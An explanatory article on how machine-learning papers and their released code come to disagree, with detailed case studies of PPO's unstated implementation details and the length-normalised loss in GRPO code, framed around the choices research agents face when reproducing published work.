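# What an automated research agent should do when a paper and its released code disagree

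## How a paper and its code come to disagree, and what each is evidence of

Machine-learning researchers usually publish a method twice, as prose and equations in a paper and as a program in a public code repository. The program often implements the method described in the paper, as readers tend to assume, but sometimes it implements a different one. Researchers call a meaningful conflict of this kind a paper–code discrepancy. Research agents (language models that use tools to read papers, run code and carry out research tasks with little human help) encounter these discrepancies when they reproduce published work or build on it. The agent then has to follow either the paper or the code, and its choice affects what its results mean.

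A small example comes from a collection of 92 real discrepancies that Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, drew from user reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. The paper in question adjusts a neural network with a technique called FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. As ML Retrospectives' *A Retrospective for "FiLM"* explains, FiLM acts on each internal feature of a network independently: it multiplies the feature by one number and adds another. In the paper, two small networks compute the scale σ and the shift μ, and a feature f becomes

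σ · f + μ

As an extra step, the repository's code passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid before using them. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the small networks produce a scale of 3 and a shift of −2, and the feature has the value 2. The paper's formula gives 4. In the code, the sigmoid turns the scale into about 0.95 and the shift into about 0.12, giving roughly 2.02. More importantly, the paper's formula allows a scale to double a feature or flip its sign, whereas in the code the scale can only shrink the feature and the shift can only increase it. The code still runs without error. Later layers may compensate, so that the sigmoid makes no important difference, or the sigmoid may be the reason the network trains well. Reading the paper and code cannot settle which. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for making machine-learning papers easier to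 reproduce, likewise cautions that a controlled comparison is needed to determine how the conflicts it lists affect performance.

### Types of discrepancy and the parts of a study they affect

Baumgärtner and Gurevych distinguish three types of discrepancy. In a *difference*, the paper and code specify conflicting versions of a step, as when the paper describes normalising a vector by its L1 norm and the code uses the L2 norm. In a *paper omission*, the code contains an important step that the paper does not mention. In a *code omission*, the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

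*Dude* (2026), a later detector built from several language-model agents, sorts disagreements into the same types by searching in both directions. It searches the code for each claim in the paper and records a code omission if it finds no counterpart. It also searches the paper for a description of what the code does and records a paper omission if there is none. If a counterpart matches only in part or contradicts the claim, the system records a conflict.

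The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Baumgärtner and Gurevych classify the sigmoid case as a paper omission because the text doesn't mention a sigmoid. But in one of their two write-ups of the case, they note that elsewhere in the paper σ and μ come from affine maps (plain linear layers). On that reading, the paper does specify the step, and the case is a difference. The label matters mainly for detection, since a pure paper omission leaves no sentence in the text to check the code against.

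Of the 92 real cases, 51 are differences, 29 are paper omissions and 12 are code omissions. The proportions vary by source, with differences making up 71.4% of the cases from GitHub and paper omissions making up half of those from reproduction reports. A plausible explanation is that people who use a repository will notice a contradiction, but only those who try to rebuild the whole study will notice an undescribed step. If so, user reports undercount paper omissions.

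A discrepancy can affect any of six parts of a study. The examples below all come from Baumgärtner and Gurevych.

| Part of the study | What the paper describes | What the code does | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Scale and shift without any squeezing function | Passes both through a sigmoid | Paper omission |
| Model | A three-layer network for graph data | Adds batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, after the first two layers | Paper omission |
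| Loss | A penalty on negative values of a constraint term | Penalises positive values instead | Difference |
| Data | Training image classifiers on original and generated images together | Loads only the generated images | Code omission |
| Training | Several update steps on each machine, with the gradients added up | Stops after one step | Code omission |
| Evaluation | Confidence as the average correctness of several sampled answers | Takes the maximum, so that one correct answer gives full confidence | Difference |

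Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude three things from their definition: bugs unrelated to the paper's description, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering such as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Bugs can be hard to distinguish from discrepancies. The loss example looks very much like a sign error, which is a kind of silent bug, a programming mistake that changes results without a crash or a warning. It counts as a discrepancy because the paper states which sign to penalise. If the paper had given no formula, the same line of code might have passed as an ordinary bug or gone unnoticed.

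### Ordinary causes

Most explanations for these disagreements are mundane. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention that one person may write the text and another the code, that authors simplify a description to keep it readable, and that code changes or late experiments may never reach the manuscript. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, add page limits, which push details out of the paper and leave them only in the code.

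Hicsonmez and colleagues also describe a less innocent pattern, in which a paper's reported scores depend on steps missing from the public code, such as ensembling (combining several models) or test-time augmentation (combining predictions over altered copies of an input). These steps can lift a method to the top of a benchmark while the paper barely mentions them. The researchers base this on their own experience and give no count.

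*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to count the causes of disagreement in bioinformatics software. The researchers checked ten projects by hand and assigned each sentence that conflicted with the code to its most likely cause. In 55% of cases, the authors seemed to have thought the missing material, often training scripts or data preparation, wasn't essential to a release. Errors in version management or publication accounted for 26.67%, and reliance on private servers or outside software for 18.33%. Ten projects is a small sample, and most of the causes are the researchers' judgements. The method also starts from sentences in the paper and looks for matching code, so it misses anything in the code that the paper leaves out. Still, the figures suggest that a step missing from a repository was often carried out but not published.

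One paper described training with a loss made of two terms, but its public code contained only one. When Xu and colleagues asked about this, the authors confirmed that they had uploaded an earlier version of the code by mistake.

### Four things to compare

That case involves the method as described, the released code, the code the authors actually ran, and the number they reported. Each is evidence of something different, so it makes no sense to treat the case as a conflict between two sources.

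A paper's description is evidence of what the authors meant to do and what they claimed to reviewers. It is weaker evidence of the exact operations they ran, because authors abbreviate and make typing errors in tables.

Released code is excellent evidence of what one commit, or saved version of the repository, does under one configuration, but it doesn't establish that this commit produced the published result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Where a repository existed, it compared the code and the paper on the reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. Abuelsamen notes that developers reorganise a repository after publication or carry it forward into the next project, so the copy a reader downloads months later may not be the one behind the paper. The default settings may also differ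 from those used in the experiment. The DeXtreme paper gives one penalty a weight of −0.25, but the repository has −0.2 in one configuration file and −0.01 in the file beside it, and the files alone don't show what weight the authors used. Some repositories are third-party implementations, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych included some of these because researchers build on them too.

The code the authors ran connects the method to the result, but outsiders seldom have it. They rely instead on substitutes of varying quality, such as a commit identifier recorded with the experiment, a saved configuration, logs, or the authors' word.

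The reported number is evidence that some run of some program produced that value, assuming nobody miscopied it. It does little to identify the program, because different programs can reach the same score and repeated runs of one program can vary widely. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an extreme case in which sixteen identical training runs of a small image classifier ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. The number is even less informative when authors publish the best of several attempts, a practice Hicsonmez and colleagues criticise.

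A paper's disagreement with its released code affects the paper's claim only if the paper also disagrees with the code the authors ran, which may not be the code they released. In the bioinformatics case, the repository held the wrong version, so the published result presumably belongs to the method in the paper. The paper on PianoMime, a system that trains simulated robot hands to play the piano, gives a reward with two weighted terms, but the released code adds up five, two of which always return zero. The first author confirmed to Abuelsamen that the released code produced the results and that the paper's description was imprecise. The two cases look the same from outside, but an agent that always followed the code would rebuild the wrong method in the bioinformatics case, and one that always followed the paper would do so for PianoMime.

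Many apparent conflicts between a paper and its code also turn out to be something else. Abuelsamen reports eight papers whose code states a different value or term, and sets aside 31 other cases. Of these, 14 came from limits in the survey's reading of the sources, eight from unreleased components, five from mismatched versions and four from inconsistencies within the paper.

### Rerun and reimplementation

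Researchers test a published result in two main ways. In a rerun, they execute the released code and check whether it produces the reported result. In a reimplementation, they write new code from the paper's description and check whether the described method produces that result.

The usual vocabulary obscures whether a result was checked with the original code or with a reimplementation. Desai and colleagues cite a review that found 34 definitions of "reproducibility" and related terms, and describe two traditions that use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings. They call work with the original code "dependent reproducibility" and reimplementation "independent reproducibility", and both require someone to check whether the implementation is correct. In their view, running another team's code without that check adds hardly any more trust than if the original team had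 rerun it.

PhysHOI is a method for training simulated human figures to handle objects. Its paper gives errors in an object's rotation a nonzero weight in the reward, but the released reward function sets those errors to zero, so the weight has no effect. Abuelsamen points out that the paper measures success only by the object's position, so a rerun could match the published result without revealing the conflict. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes more generally that running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that result may still be wrong.

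Reimplementation is more demanding. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls it labour-intensive and highly understudied. In the best-known attempt, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, so that discrepancies between text and code could not bias the attempt. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Raff succeeded with 63.5% of the papers, where success meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. This gap fits the idea that authors know things their papers leave out, though authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

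A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret. Raff lists poor explanation, omitted small details and a conflict between code and description as possible reasons, and the person reimplementing may also have made a mistake. In a definition quoted in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), the statistician Victoria Stodden held that without access to code and data, nobody can resolve differences between independent implementations of supposedly the same method.

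The two tests are more informative together than separately. If a rerun matches the published number and a careful reimplementation does not, the most likely cause is a step in the code that the paper leaves out. If the reimplementation matches and the rerun does not, the repository may hold a different version of the code from the one the authors ran. Both inferences are tentative as long as random variation between runs could explain the gap.

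### Why the matter is sharper for agents

A person who reimplements a paper may spend weeks on it, long enough to become suspicious of an odd line and write to the authors. An agent can work through many papers in that time. At each discrepancy it must choose whether to follow the paper or the code, and the choice leaves no trace unless the agent records it. The agent also can't count on noticing every conflict. The best of the 22 language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, since superseded, found fewer than half of the real ones. A clean run and a good score do not help much either because, as they observe, generated code can achieve both while implementing a method fundamentally different from the paper's.

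Agents also produce papers and repositories of their own, often without the record needed to resolve a conflict between them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy and found that 83% release code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without these, a reader has little evidence of which program produced a reported number. Another agent may accept the paper, code and number without checking them. If the first agent silently chose between someone else's paper and someone else's code, that choice then becomes part of the method the second agent starts from.

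## PPO: a reinforcement-learning method whose gains came largely from steps the paper left out

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the most widely used methods in reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017 in a short paper with public code. The code contained several steps that the paper barely mentioned or left out. Three years later another team measured what those steps contributed, so this discrepancy between paper and code is unusually well studied.

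### The clipped objective

PPO trains a neural network called a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state of the environment. The program runs the current policy for a while and records the results. It then adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and those that turned out worse become less probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better or worse than expected an action turned out. The program calculates it using a second network, the value network, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state.

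The recorded data come from the old policy, so they are a poor guide to a new policy that behaves very differently. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, therefore limits the size of each update. John Schulman, PPO's lead author, introduced TRPO with other colleagues in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO maximises the average of r · A while keeping the two policies' KL divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below a threshold. Solving this constrained problem takes a lot of computation.

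Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simpler device. PPO maximises the average, over the recorded actions, of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. For an action with an advantage of 1, the objective grows until r reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so making the action even more probable doesn't increase it. For an action with an advantage of −1, the objective grows as the action becomes less probable, but stops growing once r falls to 0.8. If an update has instead made that action more probable, with r at 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the full penalty applies.

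Schulman and colleagues credited this clipping for PPO's performance. They tested versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty on KL divergence averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training made the policy much worse than random. PPO also beat TRPO and other methods on almost all the robotics tasks. According to the paper, PPO required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program.

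### What the released code added

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares OpenAI's code with the PPO paper and lists nine additional steps in the code, which it calls code-level optimizations. The corresponding TRPO programs lacked them. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built a single program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks. The table lists the nine steps with the two teams' findings.

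| Step in the code | What it does | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the value network's predictions can usefully move in one round | Harmful, according to Andrychowicz and colleagues |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of their spread | Large effect, according to Engstrom and colleagues |
| Orthogonal initialization | Sets the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer | Large effect in Engstrom and colleagues; Andrychowicz and colleagues trace most of it to the policy's last layer |
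| Learning-rate annealing | Shrinks the size of updates during training | Large effect, according to Engstrom and colleagues |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off extreme rewards | Engstrom and colleagues did not isolate it |
| Observation normalization | Rescales inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 | Crucial on four of five tasks in Andrychowicz and colleagues |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme inputs | Little evidence of benefit in Andrychowicz and colleagues |
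| Tanh activations | Uses a particular S-shaped function between layers | Best of the functions that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of the gradient, the signal that sets each update | Small benefit in Andrychowicz and colleagues |

Value clipping changes the loss that trains the value network. The paper gives this loss as the squared error (V − T)², where V is the prediction and T the target. The code instead uses

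max[ (V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)² ]

Suppose the old prediction was 5, the target is 10 and ε is 0.2. If an update moves the prediction to 8, the ordinary squared error falls from 25 to 4. The code also clips the prediction to 5.2, which gives an error of 23.04, and uses the larger of the two errors. Moving the prediction closer to 10 would not change that error, so this state stops contributing to the update.

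Reward scaling keeps a running total, R ← γR + r, where r is the latest reward and γ is a number slightly below one. The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of the totals so far. If a game gave a hundred times as many points, the standard deviation would be a hundred times larger, so the network would train on the same numbers. One learning rate can therefore suit tasks with very different scoring.

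The initialization gives the policy's last layer very small weights, so the untrained policy chooses actions from nearly the same distribution in every state. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that shrinking these weights alone improved performance by 66% on Humanoid, a task in which the policy controls a simulated human figure. They note that publications rarely mention how the policy is initialized.

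The paper omits reward scaling, but value clipping is better described as a difference between paper and code, because the paper specifies another loss. Schulman and colleagues do disclose some steps, stating that they used tanh and showing in their appendix that the learning rate shrinks to zero for Atari video games. For the seven robotics tasks, the appendix gives a constant rate, but a later version of the code reduces it to zero there too.

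### Separating the objective from the added steps

Engstrom and colleagues first switched four of the steps (value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing) on and off in all 16 combinations. For each combination they tuned the learning rate and trained five agents on each of two tasks. The highest rewards required reward scaling, annealing and the special initialization. Testing all nine steps this way would have meant 512 combinations, which was more than they could run.

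They then trained each of the two algorithms with and without the code-level steps. They also trained a version of PPO that kept those steps but dropped the clipped objective. Each figure in the table is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with steps | PPO without steps | PPO with steps | PPO with steps, no clipped objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 | 2867 |
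| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 | 2371 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 | 831 |

PPO with its usual added steps beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without those steps, PPO's lead shrinks to 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and on Walker2d it trails by 56. On Humanoid, TRPO with the steps beats every version of PPO. This is strong evidence that the added steps cause most of the usual gap between the two methods.

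The gains can't be divided neatly between the clipped objective and the omitted steps, though. When both methods use the steps, PPO outscores TRPO by 242 points on Walker2d, so the clipped objective seems to help more with the steps than without them. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best combination of steps for TRPO and added a schedule for its KL limit, whereas they ran PPO with the repository's fixed combination. This extra tuning may explain part of TRPO's high score on Humanoid.

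Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. Their figures support this on Humanoid and, less clearly, on Hopper, but on Walker2d PPO loses 425 points without clipping, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Their conclusion also seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues reported without clipping. The learning rate probably explains part of this difference. Schulman and colleagues used the same rate for every version, while Engstrom and colleagues tuned it and chose rates about five to eight times lower for PPO without clipping than for standard PPO. Smaller updates may partly substitute for clipping.

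Other evidence favours keeping the clipped objective, even if it isn't the main reason PPO beat TRPO. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared six objectives within their common program, and PPO's did best on four of five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. TRPO wasn't in that comparison. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), removing clipping made the training of image generators less stable and lowered the final reward. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the benefits of clipping are not well understood.

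The steps also changed how training proceeded. Clipping is meant to keep each new policy close to the old one, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest probability ratios between the two consistently exceeded the limit of 1 + ε. Each round starts with a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so the objective does not restrain the first update. Under the same clipped objective, the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising without the steps, but with them it rose until about halfway through training and then fell.

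### Which version of the code is PPO?

OpenAI's PPO code changed between 2017 and 2020, so an agent told to "follow the code" would need to know which commit to follow. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces the changes through the repository's commits. OpenAI released the first version in July 2017, added a rewritten version called ppo2 that November, and merged the last changes in January 2020. The PPO paper reports a score of 274.8 on the Atari game Breakout. The repository's documentation later gave 114.26 for ppo2, and the final version scored about 409 when run for the blog post.

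According to the post, the 2020 experiments by Engstrom and colleagues and by Andrychowicz and colleagues both examined ppo2, not the first release. Their results are therefore good evidence about the PPO that later researchers adopted, but weaker evidence about why PPO beat TRPO in the 2017 paper, because the code behind that paper's figures may have had a different set of steps.

The writers chose the final version as their reference and listed 37 details, linking each to the relevant code. Thirteen apply to PPO in general, nine to Atari games, nine to robotics and other tasks with continuous actions, five to networks with a memory, and one to actions made of several discrete choices. One of the Atari details is to press the fire button at the start of certain games. The writers found no published source for it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind knew where it came from.

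They then rewrote PPO from scratch and closely matched the reference version's results. To reproduce it faithfully, they kept value clipping despite the evidence against it, and even kept what they considered a mistake, the code's failure to estimate future reward when a time limit cuts an episode short. They did use the paper's figure of eight parallel games, because they found it strange that the code set this number to the computer's processor count. They explained each of these choices, so a reader can tell which source they followed and why.

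The problem extends to language models. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) describes often-overlooked details in the code for OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models from human feedback. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes training defaults that differ without warning across three language-model training libraries, including how the code averages PPO's loss over tokens.

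### Are implementations interchangeable?

Researchers often take PPO from whichever library is convenient. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers that treated different implementations of a reinforcement-learning algorithm as equivalent. To test this assumption, they ran five PPO libraries with matching settings on 56 Atari games, training five agents with each library on each game.

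Agents from OpenAI's Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above a professional human tester in half of their trials. Agents from RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. The three stronger libraries performed similarly overall but differed significantly in nine games. A few of those nine differences may be due to chance, since 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if the libraries were identical.

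On the game Atlantis, Baselines scored about 2.09 million and the other two libraries scored under 0.95 million, a gap that chance cannot explain. Hundal and colleagues traced it to the maximum game length, which Baselines took from an older software package. Once they set the same limit in all three libraries, Baselines scored about 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games. Two other inconsistencies, in how the libraries clip and average gradients, did not account for the differences. After Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining cases, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more possible causes, one of which was value clipping.

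Tianshou's poor results may come from a scoring error. Its developers blamed a misleading code example in their repository. Tianshou scored normally in Pong and Freeway, where each success is worth one point, but got 124 in Crazy Climber, where the stronger libraries got about 110,000. Atari training code commonly reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1, and Tianshou's scores look like totals of these reduced rewards. If so, its agents may have played far better than the scores suggest. A research agent comparing libraries could make the same mistake without seeing an error message.

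Hundal and colleagues also used a different implementation to repeat part of a 2017 study that recommended settings for DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two of three conclusions changed. In both, the setting that had performed best in the original comparison now tied with at least one alternative, so the new results no longer supported the recommendation but did not reverse it.

The lesson of this research, in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". Some researchers now check their settings for this reason. For *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), a study of PPO in continuous control, the researchers read the library's settings back from saved models instead of assuming the defaults. In the same audit, they found that an analysis had accidentally replayed the same data because loading a saved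 model reset the random seed.

### What an agent loses by following only one source

An agent that implemented the paper's clipped objective and used ordinary defaults for everything else would build something close to PPO without the steps the paper left out. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, that version scored 15% to 17% below standard PPO on the three tasks. The agent might report that the published result does not reproduce. Worse, it might use the weaker version as a baseline and overstate the advantage of its own method.

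An agent that copies the released code avoids the loss of performance, but it still has only the paper's explanation of where the gains come from. If it wanted to improve another algorithm, it would probably add clipping but omit reward scaling, annealing and the initialization. It might also report a comparison between PPO and plain TRPO as a test of their objectives, even though the programs differ in many other ways.

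Research agents can create the same confusion in their own work. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each written idea for improving a classifier. They selected the program with the best development score and compared it with fresh implementations of the same idea. Across 18 tasks, the selected programs beat the original classifier by an average of 0.48 percentage points in one setup and 0.80 in another, while the fresh implementations gained only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for much of the average difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the typical task. Even so, one program's good score is weaker evidence for the idea it implements than it appears.

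### The reply that such steps are ordinary engineering

One could defend the omissions by saying that every serious program contains small adjustments and no paper can discuss them all. In *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, Ben Bales compares PPO's details to the "billion tricks floating around" in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for statistical computation. OpenAI had also released its code, so anyone could look up the missing steps.

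The reply is right about some of the steps. Observation clipping showed little benefit, and the differences in gradient clipping that Hundal and colleagues tested did not explain the gaps between libraries. Another of the 37 details is that PPO sets a tiny constant in Adam, the procedure that updates the network, to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's definition of a discrepancy excludes routine engineering much like this.

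But the reply fails for reward scaling, annealing and the initialization. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish code-level optimizations from choices such as which software library to use, because the optimizations deliberately change how training works. The PPO code included these optimizations and the TRPO code did not, so they affected the comparison that researchers used to explain PPO's success. Readers could find the steps in the released code, but could not learn from it that the comparison depended on them.

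The developers also could not have relied on judgement to decide which steps were minor. Value clipping closely resembles PPO's central idea and turned out to be useless or harmful, while the scale of one layer's starting weights had a large effect. Listing every detail takes much less work than testing each one. Writers on the ICLR Blog Track recommend such a list for anyone who uses PPO as a baseline, and an appendix to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) sets out to explain how its implementations differ from earlier codebases. A research agent can include a similar list in its report even when it has no budget to test each item.

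## PPO and GRPO for language models: a loss that the code computed differently

Developers also use PPO to train language models. The model acts as the policy, and each token it writes (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. When the task is a mathematics problem, a checking program typically gives the finished answer a single reward, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training code must then combine the losses of all the answer's tokens into one number, although one answer may be ten times as long as another. In March 2025, researchers reported that five popular codebases combined the losses in a way that did not match PPO's formula. The published formula of GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, already used the same method, so GRPO code could match its paper and still have the problem.

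### How much weight each token gets

Suppose a model writes two wrong answers to the same problem, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and each answer gets an advantage of −1, which applies to all its tokens. If the code adds up the token losses, every token in both answers receives a penalty of 1. If the code divides each answer's total by that answer's length, each token receives a penalty of 1/100 in the short answer and 1/1,000 in the long one. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents, describes four rules for combining token losses, and the table applies them to this example.

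| Rule | What the code divides by | Penalty per token, 100-token answer | Penalty per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over a constant | A fixed number, here 2,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 |
| Per-answer average | The length of each answer | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| Token average | The number of tokens in both answers together | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |

These figures leave out PPO's clipping, which has no effect at the start of an update. They also leave out a final averaging over the two answers, which would halve every row except the last.

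The per-answer average favours long wrong answers because it divides the penalty by the answer's length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the expected reward therefore contains a sum over tokens with no division by length. Dividing by length has the same effect as keeping that sum and shrinking the answer's advantage, here to −0.01 for the short answer and −0.001 for the long one, so the model learns as if the long failure were a tenth as bad as the short one.

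The effect reverses for correct answers, because the division gives a short correct answer more credit per token than a long one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a model drifts towards short answers if it is usually right and towards long ones if it is usually wrong.

### The five codebases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined the PPO code in five codebases and reported that all five divided the loss by the length of the answer. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl are general training libraries. The other two, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, came from attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

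All five implementations were written by third parties, not OpenAI, so the finding applies to what later researchers ran on language models and doesn't affect the robotics and Atari results in the 2017 PPO paper.

Whether the code conflicts with "the PPO objective" also depends on which paper defines it. Liu and colleagues write it as a sum over an answer's tokens, while the 2017 paper averages over all recorded actions. Both versions weight tokens equally regardless of the answer's length, so the code's per-answer average contradicts both. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, includes the division by length in PPO's objective. An agent using that definition would find no conflict with the five codebases.

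### GRPO has the division in its formula

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. It saves memory and computation by doing without PPO's value network. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the code calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* then gives the objective as

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

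minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Lᵢ is the length of answer i, and the factor 1/Lᵢ is the per-answer average. A program that divides by length therefore implements this formula faithfully, and a detector that compared the program with the paper would be right to report no discrepancy.

Liu and colleagues note that the PPO codebases already had the division before GRPO appeared. DeepSeek's researchers may have adopted it from that coding practice when they wrote the GRPO formula. The PPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this, since it suggests that they regarded the division as an ordinary part of PPO, but it doesn't show where they got it.

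DeepSeek's papers also differ in how they define GRPO. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the probabilities of whole answers under the new and old policies, without summing over tokens or dividing by length. An agent that decides to follow the paper therefore has to choose which paper to follow, and neither formula shows what DeepSeek's training code did.

### The corrected version and its results

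Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each answer's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length. It also doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24 and the advantages roughly quadruple.

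To compare the two methods, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, while accuracy stayed about the same. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison can't show how much of the reduction in length comes from the change to the length rule.

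The paper's best-known result is 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter model reached it after 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs. The model averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks, against 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, the strongest of the comparable models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the models also differed in their training data and prompts. The lead also comes entirely from AIME, where the Dr. GRPO model solved 13 problems and PRIME-Zero solved five. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero averages 55.9% and the Dr. GRPO model 53.5%.

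Liu and colleagues also argue that the division may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, which many people had taken as a sign of developing reasoning. Data in their appendix give some reason to doubt their explanation. Wrong answers grew from an average of 1,039 characters before training to 8,206 after it, and correct answers grew from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the division should lengthen wrong answers in particular. The comparison is rough because it excludes answers cut off at the length limit, and because training changed which questions the model got wrong.

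Hard questions need more reasoning and produce more errors, so wrong answers would tend to be longer than correct ones under any averaging rule. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this gap in a small Qwen3 model trained with the per-answer average, but the gap alone is not proof of the bias.

### The dispute over how much it matters

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a similar diagnosis four days before Liu and colleagues. Their first GRPO run reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's own system, and they suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details. In *DAPO* (2025) they argue that the per-answer average fails to penalise long answers full of gibberish and repetition. Switching to the token average raised their score only from 41% to 42%, but they kept it mainly because training became more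 stable and answer length grew more healthily. Most of the improvement from 30% to their final 50% came from other changes.

Later comparisons also found small effects on final scores. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO and did not determine why. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the corrected loss to check whether the bias had caused its results, and the trends stayed the same. The largest test is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, averaging the loss over all tokens written for the same question gave the best projected performance. But when the researchers put the per-answer average back into their finished recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, projected final performance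 changed by no more than the error margin of ±0.02.

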